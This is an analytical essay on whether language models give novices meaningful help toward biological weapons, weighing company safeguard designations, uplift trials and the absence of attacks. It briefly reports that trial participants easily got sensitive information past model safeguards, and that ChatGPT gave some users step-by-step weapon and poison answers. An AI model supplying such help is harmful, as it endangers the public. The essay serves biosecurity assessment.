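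The warnings also influenced people outside the company. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an academic review, describes how media reports, often featuring the heads of technology companies and think tanks, shaped public debate and then government activity, including biological testing by the British and American AI safety institutes. OpenAI's designation is somewhat better evidence for Amodei's forecast than Anthropic's designation is, because OpenAI had its own framework and less reason to prove a competitor right. But OpenAI was still part of the same debate and used some of the same questions.

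### Incentives

Skeptics often suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products because a dangerous model sounds powerful. If so, a company would designate harmless models more often. If that rate were 80% instead of 50% in the example above, a designation would raise belief only from 20% to 23%.

But a designation also costs money. Amodei says the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, and worries that companies will drop them to save money because nothing obliges anyone to keep them. A company reluctant to pay might designate 80% of capable models and only 20% of harmless ones. The same announcement would then raise belief to 50%. The company also bears much of *C* itself, while strangers would suffer most of *L*. A purely self-interested company would therefore act later than it should, and its decision to act would be stronger evidence.

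Anthropic does not seem to have been eager to take on burdensome safety measures. Its security standard does not cover threats from many insiders who have access to the systems that run its models, and Stein-Perlman reports that the company added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. He presumes that it could not have met the standard otherwise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a related charge on the day Opus 4 launched. Anthropic had once committed to defining its ASL-4 safeguards by the time a model reached ASL-3, but Transformer noted in early 2026 that it still hadn't officially done so. These changes made the designation easier to adopt, and the easier a precaution is, the less one can infer from a company's decision to take it.

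The two incentives probably affect different kinds of statement. Warning of danger in an essay or an interview brings attention and requires little of the company, whereas a designation commits it to running classifiers and turning away some customers. Anthropic also said in its formal statement about Opus 4 that it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, which is poor advertising. Its designations therefore deserve more trust than its executives' remarks about them.

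Emphasizing the danger can also hurt an AI company. The Cremieux guest post appeared after the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, and its author argues that Anthropic was partly responsible for the order because it had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Skeptics have interests too, and the post carried advertising from Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments for AI developers, and drew on essays by the firm's founders.

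The guest author's best argument concerns tests that outsiders can't inspect. The author, a biologist, examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems Anthropic had made available, and reported several errors within an hour. One problem was to identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The author didn't check every problem and concedes that some criticisms may be mistaken and that the secret biosecurity tests could be fine. Careless work on a public test is still a reason to trust a private one less, but it doesn't show which way any errors would skew the private results, since a badly written answer key can make a capable model look weak.

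### Did the skeptics retreat?

Amodei complains that skeptics "retreated" from their objection about Google to one about whether AI can help from start to finish. His complaint could be another argument for the warnings.

He is right that the first objection was common. Transformer also says early skepticism rested on what search engines already offered, and quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio on the "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer and hunting for the pieces. The skeptics had a point that much of the information was public, and OpenAI, which made the leading model, agreed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 identified a key risk that the model could save users time by producing "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information". The skeptics were wrong if they concluded that a faster way of finding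 and combining this information had no value.

The second objection is older than the first. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), years before ChatGPT, that state and terrorist programs had struggled because they lacked hands-on skill and were poorly organized, even when they had money and scientific information. Amodei doesn't name any skeptics, so readers can't tell whether the same people changed their argument or different people had been making each argument all along.

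In 2024, skeptics thought the other side was retreating. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, described a "brittle consensus" about the dangers of language models that had given way to a more nuanced view once the "alarmist dust" settled. ITIF thought a ban on open models would have been a severe overreaction. Each side could claim the other was retreating because people on both sides were revising their views as evidence came in, as they should.

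A skeptic who drops an objection should become more worried, though not necessarily very worried. Suppose a skeptic in 2023 gave a 20% chance that models would soon supply the missing information and, if they did, a 10% chance that they could also get a novice through the practical work, which makes the chance of both 2%. If test results then raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of both would rise to 9%. Amodei's complaint is fair against a skeptic who ignores those results and still says 2%, but one who says 9% has taken them fully into account and still thinks the capability is probably absent.

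### From a score to a chance of success

If Amodei based his phrase "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" on Anthropic's planning trial, he treated ratios of scores, 1.70 and 2.53 for the two Claude 4 models, as ratios of probabilities.

A model can raise scores on a written plan by much less, or much more, than it raises the chance of success. Suppose a plan has five essential steps, each independent of the others, and the trial's average scores are the chance of getting each step right, 25% without the model and 63% with it. The chance of completing all five then rises from about 0.1% to about 10%, a hundredfold increase, while the score becomes only two and a half times as high. If the plan also has a sixth step, some laboratory work that no novice can do with or without the model, the scores on the written plan stay the same but nobody in either group succeeds.

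Amodei's figure could therefore be far too low or far too high. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, models the risk with six parameters. They run from the number of people with the intent and resources for an attack, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A score for a written plan is evidence about only some of these parameters.

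Amodei's "doubling or tripling" is an estimate of real-world uplift, which he qualified with "may" and "perhaps". His company was more cautious. According to Transformer, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon after the essay, the company was still unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Amodei's estimate might come from unpublished modeling, but the essay doesn't explain how he arrived at it, so the estimate adds little to the published scores.

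### Accepting a claim and believing it

The companies faced what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, checking that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient calls for much stronger evidence than checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

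Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 follows Rudner's reasoning. The company required strong evidence before declaring the model safe, because a mistake could kill many people, but little evidence before treating it as dangerous, because that mistake would cost money and annoy biologists.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead state how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Neither company did this in its announcement. If Anthropic had written that it put the chance of serious novice uplift at 15%, readers would have known that the designation wasn't a finding, and they could have judged whether 15% justified the safeguards. Without a stated probability, an outsider can infer only that the company's estimate was high enough for it to act, which might mean 2% or 60%.

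In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that Jeffrey's division of labor comes too late, because scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, from dioxin research, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumors. Anyone classifying a borderline slide has to consider which mistake would be worse.

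Anthropic built caution into its assessment in several places. It reported the best of five attempts on a virology task, set what it considered a conservative limit for the planning trial, and then applied a policy that required headroom below the threshold. Each choice is defensible as a precaution, but together they allowed for danger several times before the company reached "not ruled out". Estimating how probable the capability is requires removing those allowances, and the published reports don't give enough detail to do that.

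In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing something, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, from accepting it, which is adopting it as a premise when deciding what to do. A defense lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing in it. Anthropic promised to act as though Opus 4 had passed the threshold, which is acceptance in Cohen's sense, but the third premise of the vindication argument treats it as belief.

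A company that has worked for months on the premise that its models are dangerous may come to believe it without any new evidence. Amodei's firmer January 2026 account of the Opus 4 decision may be an example. Transformer reports that by February Anthropic was describing the same protections on Opus 4.6 as "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Opus 4.6 was stronger than Opus 4, so some of the added confidence may be justified.

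How much evidence a person should demand also depends on the action. In his essay, Amodei calls voluntary safeguards a "no-brainer" but says that much more significant action will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the critic Harlan Stewart, who accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company had said it should always act as if the situation might be very bad unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That statement was about how hard AI may be to control, not biology, but it follows the same rule as the Opus 4 designation.

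Amodei's position can be consistent. A law that binds every company imposes a far greater burden than one company's classifiers, so it may need a higher probability of harm to justify it. But a law would also prevent more harm, because it would cover developers who have no safeguards. The probability needed depends on the ratio of the burden to the harm prevented, so he would have to show that a law increases the burden proportionally more than it increases the harm prevented.

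### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The 1976 vaccination campaign in the United States lets us test the vindication argument on a case with a known outcome. Early that year, a new influenza virus of a type found in pigs killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected about 200 others. Experts thought it might be related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million.

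The vaccinations began on 1 October. By then the virus had not spread beyond the base, and the pandemic never came. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

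The vindication argument would have led to the wrong conclusion. Experts warned of a pandemic, and the government then prepared for one at great expense. The campaign showed only that officials thought the chance of a pandemic was high enough to act on. It would have shown that the warning was right if governments ran such campaigns only when a pandemic was probable.

Starting the campaign may still have been reasonable. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, made Rudner's argument in his memorandum recommending the campaign when he wrote that the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary death and illness. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even if the probability of a pandemic was only 2%, the campaign would have saved an expected 1,000 lives, at a cost of $135,000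 per life.

The calculation looked different by December. If the vaccine caused about 30 deaths, and the campaign would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic, vaccination could be expected to save more lives than it took only if the chance of a pandemic exceeded 0.06%. After ten months without an outbreak anywhere else, the chance could easily have been lower. The same reasoning could support starting the campaign in March and ending it in December, and neither decision required believing that a pandemic was coming.

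Some officials came to believe that a pandemic was coming, or at least wrote as if they did. Sencer's advisers had called a pandemic possible, which was reason enough to prepare for one. Within weeks, David Mathews, the secretary responsible for health, was predicting one. He told the White House budget office that there was evidence a major epidemic would come that fall, and that projections had it killing a million Americans.

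In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for deciding more in March than they had to and for not preparing to reconsider as they learned more. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. In May 2025, Anthropic left itself more room to reconsider by calling its safeguards provisional. But Reed and colleagues found that the company's report did not specify concrete results that would have changed its conclusions.

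## Whether trials have shown the forecast uplift

Uplift trials can test directly whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine does. Researchers have run several since 2023, and the results range from no measurable effect to a fourfold improvement. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks, since some participants wrote plans, some answered questions at a computer, and some worked in a laboratory.

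### The first trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. They randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts judged how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 teams took part and that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. But with so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some requests.

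OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published the same year, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. OpenAI let the biologists use a research version with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

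These results are evidence only against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already gave planners a large advantage. They don't count against Amodei's forecast, because both studies tested models of the generation that he had described to the Senate as incomplete and unreliable, and he expected the danger two to three years later.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans don't show whether anyone could carry them out, but a trial in the summer of 2025 came much closer to testing this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were given eight weeks to learn the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a research virus that does not cause disease. A co-author's post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, describes the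 question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no biology teaching. They had goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

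The trial had three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. It had two other tasks, measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome before the trial began. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

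The results for single tasks were slightly more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). That second result is significant only without a standard correction for testing four tasks, which would require a *p*-value below about 0.013. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

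Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 stages and found that, at 21 of them, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the earlier stages to reach the later ones, so the same few people can account for a lead at many stages.

The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model would make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Using a language model could therefore modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people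 had finished.

### Why the trial could miss a moderate effect

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The work was much harder than they or their advisers expected, and the trial lost most of its statistical power because so few people finished.

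The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

The counts still provide some evidence. By a rough calculation, a split of four and five completions is about 2.6 times as probable if models make no difference as it is if they double the completion rate, and about seven times as probable as it is if they triple it. On these counts alone, someone who had given a 20% chance to a tripling and 80% to no effect should lower the 20% to about 3%. If the alternative was a doubling, the 20% should fall to about 9%. The pooled estimate, which also uses the better results on single tasks, is more favorable to the models.

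*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, argues that the single tasks are more informative because only about 6% of participants completed the full sequence. That is a good statistical reason to look at them, but the companies' thresholds concern help with making a weapon, and someone who can grow cells still can't make a virus without assembling the DNA.

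The trial is directly relevant to the 2025 designations because it used some of the same models. Anthropic had designated Claude Opus 4 five weeks before the first session, and participants had access to it throughout. They could also use GPT-5 from 7 August, the day OpenAI designated it. Safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested something close to the models' underlying ability. The result makes it less likely that these models could take novices through the whole process, but a moderate effect remained possible, so the result could not have justified removing the safeguards.

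Hong's trial also casts doubt on Amodei's estimate that models might double or triple a person's likelihood of success. The trial measured that likelihood, and the interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. Amodei may have had other work in mind, such as planning or acquiring materials, which the trial did not include.

The period covered by Amodei's forecast began midway through the trial. At that point, the best models could not supply "all the missing pieces" to most beginners, even those given a laboratory and materials. The trial could not show whether models would be able to do so by July 2026.

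The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified the DNA assembly and separated the tasks. It was also harder in that participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while a determined attacker might spend years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

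Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the sequence. Both predictions were too high. But o3 passed SecureBio's virology test years before most experts expected. Perhaps forecasters underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer hard questions and overestimated how much those answers would help in the lab.

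Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports how forecasters would respond to a much stronger result. If a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, they expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual results and one another's forecasts.

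### A fourfold gain at the computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked entirely on a computer ("in silico"). They answered biology questions or completed design and coding problems from eight sets of tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

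The difference from the laboratory trial is good evidence that the kind of task matters. A model can supply most of what a person needs to answer a written question, but growing cells takes more than a correct answer. Better models do not explain the difference, because participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also available to Hong's participants. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which came out partway through.

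The fourfold ratio also depends on the scoring. Three of the eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, used all-or-nothing marking, which magnifies small improvements. On questions with five statements, a novice who judged two-thirds of the statements correctly instead of half would get about 13% of the questions right instead of 3%. The novice's judgment would have improved, but it would still be unreliable.

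The study also had few participants. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer computing problems. Some had prompted or tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most novices would. A few found some of the questions online. But in one difficult design task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

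Even so, the gain is too large to dismiss. The control group had a search engine and plenty of time, so the gain contradicts the objection that a chatbot offers nothing beyond what people can find by searching. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

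Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above the experts but far below o3 working alone. The novices did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or overruled correct advice. A model's score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, even before any laboratory work begins.

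### Ten people at Los Alamos

People sometimes cite a pilot study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory as evidence of uplift in laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet.

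Three of the five participants with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, random assignment would produce a result at least this favorable to o1 about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four participants with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the total without o1 as three, but its account of each attempt shows two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals partly reflect human assistance.

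Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the size of the effect. They argue that such studies will usually be too small for firm statistical conclusions, and so should concentrate on how people and models work together. They observed, for example, that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button that did not exist. That problem disappeared with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

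### Written plans, from beginners to biologists

Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial than Anthropic's for Opus 4. It had more than 500 participants, 139 of whom worked on biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. Some planned with a search engine and others with a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

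To count as "material" uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Of the four types of weapon, only radiological weapons showed a gain that met this standard, so no gain in biology counted as material. The standard makes false positives unlikely, but it would miss a smaller benefit or one that appeared only in revised plans.

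Graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of the biological plans. The model taught some participants very well without materially improving their plans, which is further evidence that good answers from a model may not improve a user's performance. This finding does not refute Anthropic's result for Opus 4, because Amazon did not name its model and outsiders cannot compare the two.

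More recent planning trials face a different problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared its open model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing open model. Most participants scored zero, and when almost everyone fails, a trial is unlikely to detect a difference between two models. The trial also measured only how much more Beam helped than Kimi K3, a difference that could be zero even if both models helped much more than the internet does. Reflection AI says it is running laboratory trials.

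Anthropic's later trials involved people who already knew biology. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, but their plans still contained errors that would have caused them to fail. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, biologists with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

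The Mythos Preview ratio is about 1.7, lower than the figure for the older Opus 4.5. The lower ratio doesn't mean the newer model is less helpful, because with a control score of 0.37, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 2.7.

A better written plan probably helps a biologist more than a novice, because someone with years of laboratory experience can often carry out good instructions and notice errors in them. These trials are therefore fairly good evidence that models help trained people, and are more relevant to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to its threshold for novices. They don't show how far that help extends, because nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory.

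The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested both models and their users, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This is evidence that models have the necessary knowledge. But the finding concerns what models can write, and Hong's trial showed how much can go wrong between a model's answer and a novice's result.

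### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

The laboratory results may be weak because novices lack tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but even moving a small amount of liquid depends on the angle of the instrument, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand. Some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

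In a companion essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds that the overall chance of an attack remains extremely low even if AI helps with some steps, because every step must work. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time.

That holds only if the model helps with one or two steps. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70% would make overall success about ten times as likely. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that models help little with physical work, which is the point in dispute.

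Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reject that claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to untrained people who have done difficult technical work, such as the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his attack in 2011. They also argue that scientists have written down much of what it takes to construct a pathogen. They conclude that three models from 2024 could already guide a user accurately through recovering a live virus.

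The Norwegian case shows that one determined person succeeded with explosives, but not how many others tried and failed, or whether work with living material leaves as much room for error. Brent and McKelvey also judged the guidance that models produced rather than what beginners did with it. Hong and colleagues tested beginners the following summer, with stronger models, and about 95% of those given the models did not complete the core tasks.

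Yet the same trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the participants without models managed it anyway. Assembling DNA caused more trouble, and the models often failed at the intellectual part of that work, recommending wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

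For SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and give an example in which a 2026 model recommends the right materials and method where an earlier one got both wrong.

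The trial's result should still apply to the models of 2026 if beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, since a better chatbot would not have helped them much. If they failed because they followed bad advice, the result could already be out of date. The conversations suggest that bad advice explains at least some of the failures, but better advice may only help more beginners reach the next difficulty.

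There is also good evidence for Olvera's side. So many participants struggled to measure liquids accurately that on the second day Hong and colleagues introduced a lower standard for moving on to the next tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. People who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

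The dispute is partly about whether to consider typical beginners or unusually determined ones. Olvera is right about typical beginners, and these trials give no evidence that mid-2025 models made laboratory work easy. Brent and McKelvey are concerned with unusually determined people, and five people in Hong's trial completed the core tasks without a model. A danger that depends on rare individuals could grow without much change in the average beginner's results.

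### What the results mean for the forecast

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an academic review, warns against directly comparing uplift in written work with uplift in a laboratory. The results are easier to understand when separated by user and task.

| Users | Task | Main results | Bearing on Amodei's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Questions and problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with models (Zhang and colleagues) | Supports the claim that models can supply much of the missing knowledge |
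| Novices | Written attack plans | Higher scores with Claude Opus 4, but no material uplift in biology with Amazon's model (Gupta and colleagues) | Mixed, and no evidence of plans that would work |
| Novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% completion with models, 6.6% without (Hong and colleagues) | Evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025 |
| Trained biologists | Written protocols and plans | Clearly higher scores with recent Claude models, but no fully workable plan | Supports help for people who already have much of the skill |

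Amodei's forecast was largely right by 2025 if he meant that models would give people knowledge they could not easily find, though "all the missing pieces" was too strong. If he meant that models would enable many new people to complete the practical work, the only large laboratory trial showed no sign of this at the start of his forecast period. Models improved considerably over the following year, and the review of the trial's conversations gives some reason to expect newer ones to do better.

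A repeat of Hong's trial with current models would be a useful test. If the completion rate without a model is again about 6.6%, the trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, but the original 75 or so per group would be enough to detect a fourfold increase. Amodei predicted that models would supply everything a beginner lacked, so he should expect an effect at least that large.

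## What the absence of an attack shows

By early October 2026, public reporting showed no confirmed case of someone using a language model to carry out a biological attack. People who doubt the warnings of such attacks often point this out. Amodei himself wrote in January that people had already used language models in attacks, "just not with biology". News coverage is incomplete, however, and misses attempts much more often than casualties.

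### Casualties, arrests and attempts

The nearest thing to a casualty is an alleged poisoning. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit in which a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, partly by answering her questions about a poisonous plant. He became violently ill in 2025. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case the following April, citing insufficient evidence. Even if his account is true, a domestic poisoning is very different from the large-scale attack Amodei warned about.

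Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old man on 19 June 2026 after OpenAI reportedly alerted the FBI to his ChatGPT conversations, according to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT*. Police allege that he discussed killing his son and attacking schools, churches and police officers, and that he looked for information about poisons, including the plant toxin ricin. He denies intending to harm his son. He left custody in August because the investigation was delayed, and prosecutors had not charged him. Much of what police describe concerns a pistol and a hired killer, so this was at most a violent plot that included some questions about toxins.

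Other toxin cases may have no connection with AI. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported a federal indictment in early October. The charges concern possession, so a court could convict the man without establishing whether he had consulted a chatbot. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists similar cases from 2003 to 2013, long before ChatGPT. If police find chatbot conversations in a future case, they will still have to ask whether the person could have made or obtained the toxin without the chatbot.

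An attempt can stay hidden for years. In 2011, another Ohio man admitted that a coffee can in his foreclosed home contained ricin he had made ten years earlier.

Attempts are the hardest to count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. The cases involved research that could serve medicine or weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one, Anthropic's classifier blocked work on a grant application linked to a military research institute. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. Anthropic estimated that the model had given only limited uplift.

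The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which is more than the cases establish. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced". Vaccine research can look a lot like weapons work. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* reported that a 30-day review found about 35 cases of worrying research, but that Anthropic could not always tell whether the user meant harm.

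A Wall Street Journal investigation found hundreds more requests at OpenAI. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that after a summer 2025 update to ChatGPT, users around the world asked it how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and the models gave step-by-step answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities. Another Romanian summary, Mediafax's *WSJ*, adds that it was unclear whether people making such requests to chatbots were trying to build weapons or just testing how the models would respond.

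The public would almost certainly notice an attack that killed thousands of people, although investigators might struggle to prove that the outbreak was deliberate or that a model had helped. But a failed attempt in a garage might never be noticed.

### The argument from silence

The skeptic's argument runs as follows:

1. If language models had enabled many more people to carry out a biological attack, someone would probably have done so by now.
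2. If someone had, the public would probably know.
3. The public knows of no such attack.

The skeptic concludes that the models probably have not had that effect. The third premise fits the record, and the second is reasonable for attacks with many casualties. The first is doubtful because it depends on how often people who could carry out an attack try to do so.

If attacks occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*λt*). About sixteen and a half months have passed since Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4. Rounding up to eighteen months, or *t* = 1.5, slightly favors the skeptic.

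The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated an annual risk of 0.3% without the AI capability and 1.5% with it. These estimates cover only very deadly epidemics in 2028, so applying them to 2025 and 2026 is a simplification. The probability of eighteen months without such an epidemic is 99.6% at the lower rate and 97.8% at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, which would reduce a 50% belief in the higher rate to about 49.5%.

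The same silence is much stronger evidence against a forecast of frequent attacks.

| Forecast | Chance of eighteen quiet months | Quiet time needed to shift the odds tenfold toward the 0.3% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 99.6% | Not applicable |
| 1.5% a year | 97.8% | About 190 years |
| One event in ten years | 86% | About 24 years |
| One event a year | 22% | About 2.3 years |
| Three events a year | 1% | About 9 months |

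Anyone who expected several visible attacks a year was wrong. Amodei did not give a rate in 2023, and in January 2026 he wrote that he would bet against attacks occurring the instant they became widely possible. He thought the chances added up to "a serious risk of a major attack" across millions of people and a few years. If that means one attack every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in five years is 39%, and the chance of none in eighteen months is 86%. Anthropic had also put AI and biological risk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" in 2025. Amodei and the skeptics should both have expected no attack so far, so the absence of one does little to settle their disagreement.

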